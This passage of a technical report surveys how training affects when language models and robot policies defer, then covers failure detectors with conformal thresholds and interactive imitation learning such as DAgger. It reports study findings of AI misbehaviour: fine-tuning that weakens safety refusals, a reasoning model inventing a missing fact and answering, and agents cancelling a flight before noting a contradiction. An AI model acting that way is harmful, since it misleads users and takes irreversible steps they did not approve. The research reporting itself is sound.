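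The model will struggle to pick out the right answer from the plausible ones, because the fact is new to it. But it can easily become more likely to attempt an answer. If it starts with a 20% chance of saying "I don't know", cutting that to zero lowers the loss on this example by $-\ln 0.8\approx 0.22$, even if the model learns nothing about the fact. The same change lowers the loss on every other question where the model might otherwise abstain.

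### Three controlled experiments

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this by changing the labels on the questions a model couldn't answer. They measured how unfamiliar a trivia question was by giving the base model, Llama 2 7B, a few worked examples and counting how many of its 12 attempts were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data, keeping the other training details the same.

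| Labels in the training data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The random placement is the most informative part of the experiment because it shows that deferrals have to be attached to questions that this particular model can't answer. Refusal-aware tuning applies the same principle.

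Kang and colleagues explain the pattern as a "blind guess". If the model can't learn the individual answers to its unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower the loss by learning which answers are common among them:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the label on question $x_i$, and $P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. To check this, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions, labeling half of the unfamiliar ones B and the other half C. Among the familiar questions, all four letters were equally common. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D.

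Networks without pretraining tend to drift towards the best constant answer for their whole training set, as an earlier section described, whereas Llama 2 drifted towards the best constant answer for the unfamiliar part. Llama 2's behaviour is better for deferral, because twenty stops in half a million steps hardly affect the overall average but could make up much of the unfamiliar part. These experiments used short questions, so they don't settle whether robot policies built on pretrained models behave this way.

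Unfamiliar examples can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model PaLM 2-S on questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

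The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. After five to ten passes through the data, when it did best on a separate set of questions, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and the unknown facts had become harmful. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship as

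$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|},$$

where $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. This simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of them costs about four percentage points.

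The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered, accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. The test used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so it measured how much worse the model got at facts it knew, not whether it abstained on facts it didn't know.

Stopping early or filtering out the unknown facts avoids most of this harm. But keeping only the easiest facts isn't ideal. With early stopping, a model trained on facts the base model always got right scored 40.5% on the full test. A model trained on facts the base model only sometimes got right scored 43.6%, mostly because it did better on other facts of that kind.

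The third experiment, from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), started with two chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They refuse because of a policy, not because they lack an answer. The researchers fine-tuned both models for a single pass on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. On a safety test, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary data set, also weakened both models' refusals.

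Mixing in examples of refusals repaired some of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above the original 5.5%. So a shortage of refusals in the new data probably wasn't the whole cause. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage with the same data, which suggests that fine-tuning also disrupts earlier training more generally.

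### Which stage of training weakens abstention

Commercial assistants are trained in several stages, on data much more varied than a set of trivia questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such models abstain, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of some maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question.

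The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one data set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did hardly any better than the version with 8 billion. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

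To see where in training the problem arises, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Starting from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the stages were:

1. supervised fine-tuning on written answers
2. training on pairs of answers, one of them preferred to the other
3. reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

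Abstention improved on most types of question during the first two stages, so fine-tuning on written answers doesn't suppress it on every type. The exception was questions with missing context, on which the model abstained less often than the base model, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few questions of this type. Results for a 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this.

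Their suggestion fits the experiments on unfamiliar questions, where a model's response depended on what its training data showed for similar cases. But it is still a conjecture, because they compared successive stages of one training process, not two versions of the fine-tuning data. The base model's starting score may also be too high. The benchmark counts any response that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, and a base model might avoid one simply because it hasn't learned to answer questions.

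Abstention fell again during reinforcement learning, and a shortage of examples of it in the earlier data can't explain that drop. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward, which favours definite answers and is applied only to problems that have them.

They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, and the abstention of these two was 24% worse on average. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's outputs. The final answer often left out doubts that appeared in the chain of steps. In one failure, s1.1 invented a fact that was missing from the problem and then solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy,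 but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) later found a similar gap in seven reasoning models, all of which abstained less well than people did. The difference between how well they answered and how well they abstained was also larger than in their non-reasoning counterparts.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model notices that information is missing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that *AbstentionBench* counts a very hard maths problem as answerable even if the model has no chance of solving it. Their own models, trained with a reward for falling back when they are likely to fail, also abstain on such problems, and the benchmark marks this as a mistake.

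### Newer assistants ask more often

Models released in 2026 differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right answer among the options. With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5.05 percentage points on average, much less than it should have, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A model that abstains often may therefore be little better at telling which questions to decline.

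Language models have become much more likely to ask for missing information. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 500 requests for *HumanAgencyBench*, each lacking something crucial. Another model scored the responses out of ten, taking off points if, for example, a clarifying question missed the most important gap. The average score across 25 models was 24.2%, and 12 of the older ones scored below 10%. The four newest (two versions of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

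An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. Whether a model asks can evidently depend on superficial features of the prompt. Because every request in the test needed clarification, a high score doesn't show that a model asks only when it should. Sturgeon and colleagues add that experienced users may knowingly leave a request vague because they prefer a quick answer based on reasonable assumptions.

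*AgentAbstain* avoids this problem by testing each agent on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is fine to carry out, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to carry out. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

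They reached these scores in different ways:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Newer Claude models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining. So more capable models don't automatically ask more clarifying questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that abstention didn't improve steadily with model size or amount of training.

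Agents handled 67% of pairs correctly when a tool was missing, but 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. When told to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction, which leaves the traveller without a flight.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) adds evidence from everyday use, based on about 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 12% to ask for missing credentials or access.

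Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these figures show what such training may achieve, not what a model learns from ordinary answers. They also don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Complex tasks give the agent more chances to ask questions, including unnecessary ones, and a planning feature in the product may have prompted some of the stops.

### How much deferral pretraining supplies

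Pretraining text contains many examples of people admitting ignorance or asking what somebody meant. Perhaps a base model has already learned from them how to defer and needs little further training to do it, in which case a shortage of deferrals in the fine-tuning data would hardly matter.

Experiments with prompts lend this some support. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 questions that all called for abstention because the prompt supplied no evidence. GPT-4o abstained on none of them by default. When instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking, it abstained on all 100, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62. But a model that declined every question would also have had a perfect score.

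*AbstentionBench* offers better evidence, because it includes questions that a model should answer. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) describing when to abstain. It increased abstention without making many more of the abstentions wrong. The trivia experiment supports the same conclusion. After training, Llama 2 said "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions it had never seen, so the base model must already have had some internal signal of what it knew, and fine-tuning taught it what to say in response.

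Such a signal doesn't lead to deferral by itself, though. The reasoning models that voiced doubts still went on to answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures what share of the responses that notice missing information also abstain. Agents have the same difficulty. In *AgentAbstain* tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool's output.

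Models therefore seem to learn from pretraining how to express deferral and, to some extent, when it is appropriate, while later training strongly affects whether they do it. That would explain why a well-chosen prompt or set of labels can have such a large effect, and why a single pass of training on ordinary answers can undo so much of the behaviour.

The deferrals in pretraining text do share a limitation with the packing worker's stops, because they reflect the limits of the people who wrote them, not the model's. Also, many people who don't know an answer write nothing.

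## Detecting unfamiliar situations from routine demonstrations alone

If the packing arm's policy hasn't learned when to stop, an engineer can add a separate detector that monitors each run and raises an alarm. The detector is easiest to train on labelled failures, but routine demonstrations contain few or none. Staging failures can damage the robot, and no team could stage them all. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways one policy failed to put a square nut on a peg, from never picking up the nut to leaving it slightly tilted.

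The usual substitute is to base a novelty score on successful runs and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### Ways to score novelty

One early score was reconstruction error. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, used it on a neural network that steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. The network had far fewer internal units than pixels, so it could encode only the common features of its training images, such as road edges. Pomerleau trained it to output a copy of each image along with the steering direction. If $I$ is the image and $R$ is the copy, the score is

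$$1-\rho(I,R),\qquad \rho(I,R)=\frac{\overline{IR}-\bar I\,\bar R}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R},$$

where the bars are averages over pixels and the $\sigma$ values are standard deviations. A poor copy has a low correlation $\rho$ with the original and so a high score.

The score had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error on a quarter-mile drive that began on a one-lane road like those in training and ended on an unfamiliar two-lane street. The vehicle drove more slowly when the score was high. It could also run several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and follow the one with the lowest score.

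Pomerleau attributed this success to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of training situations. Modern networks can often reconstruct images unlike any they were trained on, so the error stays low. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tested reconstruction error on ten real robot tasks. The error separated abnormal images from normal ones no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, although it reached 0.81 on a separate soldering task.

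Another approach is to train several copies of a policy and measure how much they disagree. The copies should agree where the demonstrations show what to do, and are more likely to differ elsewhere. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, apply this to policies that start with random noise and turn it into a movement in $N$ small steps. At each step, the policy computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which to change the unfinished movement. For $M$ copies and an input $y$ (camera images, joint positions and an instruction), the score is

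$$u(y)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\left\|v_i(x^{(i)}_\ell,y)-v_j(x^{(i)}_\ell,y)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $x^{(i)}_\ell$ is copy $i$'s unfinished movement at step $\ell$, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the velocities that copies $i$ and $j$ compute for it. The value $s_\ell$ rises from 0 towards 1 over the steps, so later disagreements count for more. The expectation averages over the starting noise.

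Two copies were enough for most of the experiments and took 89 milliseconds per decision on a real robot. Four copies raised accuracy on the robot from 73% to 78% but took 251 milliseconds. The copies started from the same pretrained model and were fine-tuned on the same data in a different order, so they could still produce the same wrong output.

*Random network distillation* doesn't need extra copies of the policy. It starts with a network $g$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations from successful runs. The score for an observation $o$, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* defines it, is

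$$\|f_\theta(o)-g(o)\|.$$

$f_\theta$ has learned to match the arbitrary outputs of $g$ only on familiar observations, so the gap between their outputs tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones.

Density estimation asks how probable an observation would be in a successful run. Xu and colleagues introduce a score of this kind called logpZO. They train a network $f_\theta$ to turn observations from successful runs into noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. For a new observation, the method computes

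$$Z(o)=o+f_\theta(o,0)$$

and uses $\|Z(o)\|^2$ as the score. The 0 marks the start of the path from observation to noise. A familiar observation should produce noise of ordinary size, while an unfamiliar one may land much further from the centre. This isn't guaranteed, and Rolland and colleagues note that density models often rate abnormal images as more probable than normal ones.

### FAIL-Detect, from score to alarm

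Xu and colleagues built logpZO into a detector called FAIL-Detect, which can also use other scores. It works as follows:

1. Train the score on successful demonstrations.
2. Run the finished policy, keep the successful runs and split them into two groups. Average the first group's scores at each time $t$ to get $\mu_t$.
3. For each run $j$ in the second group, find the furthest that its score $r_{j,t}$ rises above that average, $D_j=\max_t\,(r_{j,t}-\mu_t)/m_t$, where $m_t$ allows for larger normal variation at some moments than at others.
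4. Choose $h$ so that about 95% of the $D_j$ values are no higher, and set the threshold to $\eta_t=\mu_t+h\,m_t$.
5. In use, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds $\eta_t$.

The threshold changes over time because the score does. If gripping a carton always raises the score, a constant threshold has to be above that peak, so it misses a smaller but abnormal rise later in the run.

The researchers compared nine scores, including two existing methods, STAC and PCA-kmeans. STAC samples 256 plans at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations. In simulation, the robots put a nut on a peg, moved a can, passed a hammer between two arms and assembled a frame. Real two-armed robots folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The researchers created unfamiliar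 conditions by, for example, raising a camera by 10 cm partway through a simulated run or giving a real robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones.

The evaluation used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but these averages use whichever detection score did best in each test, which a team couldn't know in advance. In simulation, logpZO ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, STAC in nine and PCA-kmeans in three.

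The methods differed more clearly in speed. logpZO was among the three fastest methods in seven of eight simulated settings, while STAC's alarms usually came after a successful run would have ended. In the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, and STAC took 352 steps to raise an alarm. With a time-varying threshold, STAC took only 119 steps. Much of the delay therefore came from how STAC set its threshold, though the change also lowered its accuracy on some other tasks.

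### What a conformal threshold guarantees

FAIL-Detect's threshold is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to set limits without assuming that scores follow a particular distribution. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a simpler version. For each of four surgical tasks, they ran the policy until they had 19 successful runs and recorded the highest score in each. With $N$ such maxima in ascending order and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the maximum at position

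$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 20\times 0.95\rceil=19.$$

The threshold for a 5% target is therefore the highest of the 19 maxima.

This works because a new successful run raises a false alarm only if its maximum score is higher than those of all 19 other runs. If the 20 runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't make any of them more likely to have an extreme score, each has the same one-in-20 chance of having the highest maximum. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. With only 18 runs, the formula would require a 19th maximum, so 19 is the smallest number of runs that supports a 5% target.

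The ranking has to use each run's maximum because an alarm at any moment interrupts the whole run. Using the second-highest of the 19 maxima as the threshold would double the bound to 10%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also tries a separate threshold for each time step, but its guarantee doesn't apply to this version. This version gave the best trade-off between accuracy and early warning, but it raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, when the targets ranged from 1% to 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its detector's threshold with an uncorrected quantile, without the $N+1$ in the formula, and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

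The 5% figure is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the team might have collected. If the 19 runs happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. More than 10% of future successes will raise an alarm if all 19 maxima fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution. If the runs are independent, the probability of this is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found the same problem in its experiments, where many individual detectors exceeded the target even though the average met it.

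The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A detector that never raises an alarm meets any false-alarm target. Huang and colleagues came close to this with an alternative score based on how uncertain their model was about what would happen next, calibrated on the same 19 runs per task. Using the wrist camera, it raised no false alarms in 80 successful runs but missed 307 of 320 failures.

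A guarantee about missed failures requires examples of danger. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates on dangerous examples, and needs about $1/\epsilon$ of them to limit the share of missed dangers to $\epsilon$. With 19 dangerous runs, a team could set the alarm threshold at the lowest of their peak warning scores. The next dangerous run would then have at most a one-in-20 chance of staying below the threshold, provided that it was exchangeable with the 19. However, the threshold could be so low that many safe runs cross it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits a warning system for a simulated drone to 25 unsafe flights, and finds that adding safe flights reduces false alarms while keeping the guarantee.

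### The surgical detector's results

The score that Huang and colleagues recommend did far better than the one based on uncertainty. It uses a *world model*, a network that learns how the camera view normally changes in response to the robot's commands. Given four recent images and the next four commands, this network models the range of images that would normally follow. The detector scores the image that actually follows by converting it into noise, much as logpZO does. The world model learned only from successful demonstrations, 250 per simulated task and 100 per task on a real surgical robot.

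The table shows how many of the 320 failed runs the detector caught, along with the results for logpZO, which the researchers adapted and calibrated on the same runs.

| Type of failure | Example | World model, wrist camera | World model, fixed camera | logpZO, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | The robot drops the needle | 96.7% | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| Position | The ring doesn't line up with the post | 82.0% | 18.0% | 86.0% |
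| Disturbed scene | A stray needle appears | 98.8% | 77.5% | 56.3% |
| Sensing or movement | Blood obscures the view | 99.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| All failures | | 95.6% | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| *False alarms in successful runs* | | *2.5%* | *0%* | *2.5%* |

The choice of camera made a large difference. Most of these failures happen near the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera shows up close. Detection from the fixed camera raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the failures.

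logpZO did better than the world model only on position errors. Some of these runs start with an object in an unusual place, so the recent images the world model relies on are already abnormal. Huang and colleagues suggest this could weaken its score. When an alarm from either method counted, the two together caught 97.2% of failures and raised false alarms in 3.8% of successes.

The researchers caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open or overlaying blood on the image. Using the wrist camera, the detector caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced on its own. A test with only staged failures would have overestimated how well the detector works in use. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood to 3.44 seconds for unusual starting positions.

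### Alarms about harmless novelty

The blue box from the start of the report would trigger many of these detectors, even though the arm can pack it. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because a blue box isn't exchangeable with the brown ones used to set the threshold. When Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions on their real robots but kept the thresholds from ordinary conditions, most methods did worse, and some flagged almost every successful run. Recalibrating under the new conditions helped, but that requires successful runs in those conditions, which a team doesn't have for a situation it hasn't anticipated. Some alarms may have been reasonable, since many successful runs were slow or jerky.

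In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) independently tested FAIL-Detect on six real tasks, with only ten calibration runs for each. It caught 91% of failures on average but also flagged 34% of successes, and someone would have to check each of those false alarms. The false alarm rate was 92% for towel folding, perhaps because cloth rarely lies the same way twice.

Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines random network distillation with a measure of how scattered the policy's possible actions are. With thresholds set separately for each time step, a detector that required both signals caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successes. When either signal was enough, the detector caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of successes.

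Measuring disagreement between copies of a policy can also help, because the copies may agree on how to pack a blue box even if none has seen one. In Römer and colleagues' tests, the disagreement score raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, against 64% for logpZO. These figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%, so its higher balanced accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

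Rolland and colleagues deal with harmless novelty more directly in their detector FIDeL, which adds a *semantic filter* that judges what the unusual thing is. FIDeL first divides each demonstration image into patches and stores the average features of every patch at every time step, along with how much they vary. It then compares the patches of a new image with those stored for each time step $t$. If $C_t[p,q]$ is the difference between stored patch $p$ and new patch $q$, the novelty score is

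$$\min_t\,\min_{\gamma}\sum_{p,q}\gamma_{pq}\,C_t[p,q],$$

where $\gamma$ says how much of each new patch to match with each stored one. Choosing the cheapest overall match allows objects to shift a little, and choosing the best time step allows the robot to work faster or slower than the expert. Conformal thresholds for each patch and time step then determine whether the image is abnormal.

If an image looks unusual compared with the demonstrations, a vision-language model receives it along with a matching frame from a demonstration, a description of the task and a map of the image's most unusual areas. The model determines whether the robot has failed or can carry on. The robot should carry on if somebody walks past in the background, but stop if a cup has spilled.

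To test FIDeL, the researchers recorded ten household and industrial tasks with both harmless oddities and real failures. FIDeL's accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. They also tested it on a soldering robot controlled by a learned policy. Without the filter, the share of images that the detector correctly left unflagged fell by 23 points once harmless oddities counted as normal. The filter recovered much of this loss, and FIDeL then caught 85.8% of failures but still flagged 25.2% of the other images. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and each query to the vision-language model takes time.

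### Dangerous cases that look ordinary

A semantic filter runs only after the novelty score raises an alarm, so it can't catch failures that the score misses. The stiff carton flap, for example, looks ordinary until it slips out of the gripper. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their disagreement score may also miss situations that look simple but are physically difficult.

Some of these failures can be detected if the score covers more than a single moment. When Huang and colleagues froze the camera feed, each repeated image looked normal on its own. logpZO caught one of the ten frozen runs from the wrist camera and none from the fixed camera, and random network distillation caught none from either. The world model caught nine from the wrist camera and all ten from the fixed camera, because the commands should have changed the image but didn't. From the wrist camera, it also caught all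 20 runs in which the gripper drifted sideways while holding a ring, while logpZO and random network distillation missed all 20. For a frozen camera, a simple check for repeated images might be enough.

Errors are harder to detect in longer sequences. If a robot has to press buttons in a certain order, every image of a wrong sequence can look like one from a correct sequence. Rolland and colleagues say that FIDeL can miss such errors, partly because it matches each image to whichever time step fits best. *RAFAIL* (2026) is designed to make subtle failures easier to detect by scoring the relationships between the objects that matter for the task instead of the whole scene.

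Normal variation can also hide failures by raising the threshold for flagging them. Zheng and colleagues propose a score that compares the policy's latest plan with the one it made a step earlier. Across their six tasks, the score caught 92% of failures and flagged only 2% of successes. But it missed half of the failed towel folds, because the policy's plans for handling cloth varied a lot even in successful attempts.

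None of these scores can detect the tear hidden on the carton's underside until the carton gives way, because its images are the same as those of an undamaged carton.

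## Asking the expert: takeovers, corrections and what they guarantee

When a detector stops the packing arm, somebody has to deal with the carton. If the recorder is running, what they do becomes a new demonstration that starts from a situation the arm actually reached. *Interactive imitation learning* turns this into a loop. Welte and Rayyes describe the steps in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025). A team trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations, runs it, has a human correct its errors as they happen, and updates the policy with the corrections.

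### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the standard version of this loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and the team trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The team runs the policy. In round $i$, the expert may still control each step with probability $\beta_i$, which shrinks over the rounds.
3. For every situation that comes up, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
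4. The team adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new policy.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the team keeps whichever policy does best in a separate test.

In the simplest version, the expert has full control in the first round and none afterwards. Ross and colleagues report that this often works best.

Their analysis shows which mistakes the loop can help with. If $\epsilon$ is a policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches by itself, its expected cost over $T$ steps satisfies

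$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Under some assumptions about the loss, and with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy for which $\epsilon$ is close to the best that any candidate policy could achieve on the situations visited in training.

For a 50-step packing task with an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.15 extra steps if the worker can repair any mistake in three steps ($u = 3$). If a mistake on the first step can burst the carton, $u$ is 50 and the bound is 2.5 extra steps, the same as the worst case for plain cloning. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on somebody being able to undo the mistakes.

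### Who decides when the expert acts

DAgger is awkward for human experts. An expert who supplies actions while the policy moves the arm can't feel the effect of their commands. If control switches back and forth, the arm seems to lag, and people tend to overcorrect.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control. The policy runs until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The human then steers it back to safety without interruption, and only this stretch is added to the training data. In a test on a simulated road with parked cars, all methods started from a policy cloned on 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning, with fewer collisions and departures from the road.

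This method needs someone to watch the whole time. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead has the learner decide when to call the expert, based on both novelty and risk, within a budget. Using both makes sense because novelty alone would flag the blue box and miss the stiff flap. The budget can also set the threshold. If an operator can respond on 1% of steps, the team can choose the level that only 1% of recent scores exceed.

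Considering risk as well as novelty doesn't always help. Khanal and colleagues compared several rules for when to ask the expert in ten simulated settings, with 20 added demonstrations each. Policies trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 88.5% for a rule based on disagreement between copies of the policy. Each of these two rules did better than the other in five settings.

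### What a takeover records

When a supervisor takes over, the correction shows what to do next, and its timing suggests that the policy was in trouble. Stretches without a takeover suggest that the supervisor found the policy's behaviour acceptable.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning, a method that learns from both when the human takes over and when they don't. It treats situations without a takeover as good and encourages the policy to stay in them. Because people need time to react, it marks situations as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the human hands back control.

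A fixed allowance for reaction time may not be enough. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's latest action was nearly as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People tended to take over after a period in which progress had stalled or reversed. The researchers model this by estimating how promising each situation is. A takeover becomes more likely if that estimate has risen over the last $k$ steps by less than $\delta$, the least progress that people tolerate. Simulated supervisors that followed this rule produced the same ranking of six learning methods as real people did. That is encouraging, but six methods are few and the researchers had tuned $k$ and $\delta$ on human data.

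If supervisors wait for a stall before taking over, the mistake that caused it may have happened much earlier, in a stretch that the method marks as good. And if a movement bursts a carton at once, they have no stall to notice.

### When silence misleads

How much we can infer from a lack of intervention depends on how often the supervisor notices problems. Suppose 5 of every 100 packings go wrong. A supervisor who steps in on 90% of those leaves an average of 0.5 bad packings with the 95 good ones, so about 0.5% of the uninterrupted packings are bad. A supervisor who watches six arms at once and catches only 40% leaves three, so about 3% are bad, which is not much better than the original 5%. A method that treats every uninterrupted packing as good would use both records in the same way.

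Missed problems are worse if they are all of one kind. A supervisor who can't see the underside of the cartons never intervenes over a torn base, so the record makes packing torn cartons look consistently acceptable. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly spot and react to danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* similarly avoids interactive imitation because that approach works well only when the expert intervenes consistently.

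*MILE* (2025) notes that earlier methods give uninterrupted stretches different weights without modelling why the expert didn't intervene, and proposes a model of that decision. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) drops the assumption that avoiding takeovers is enough to identify the right policy. For example, an expert might never take over from an arm that leaves every box slightly crooked, just as they wouldn't from one that packs the boxes straight.

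### Recovering before correcting

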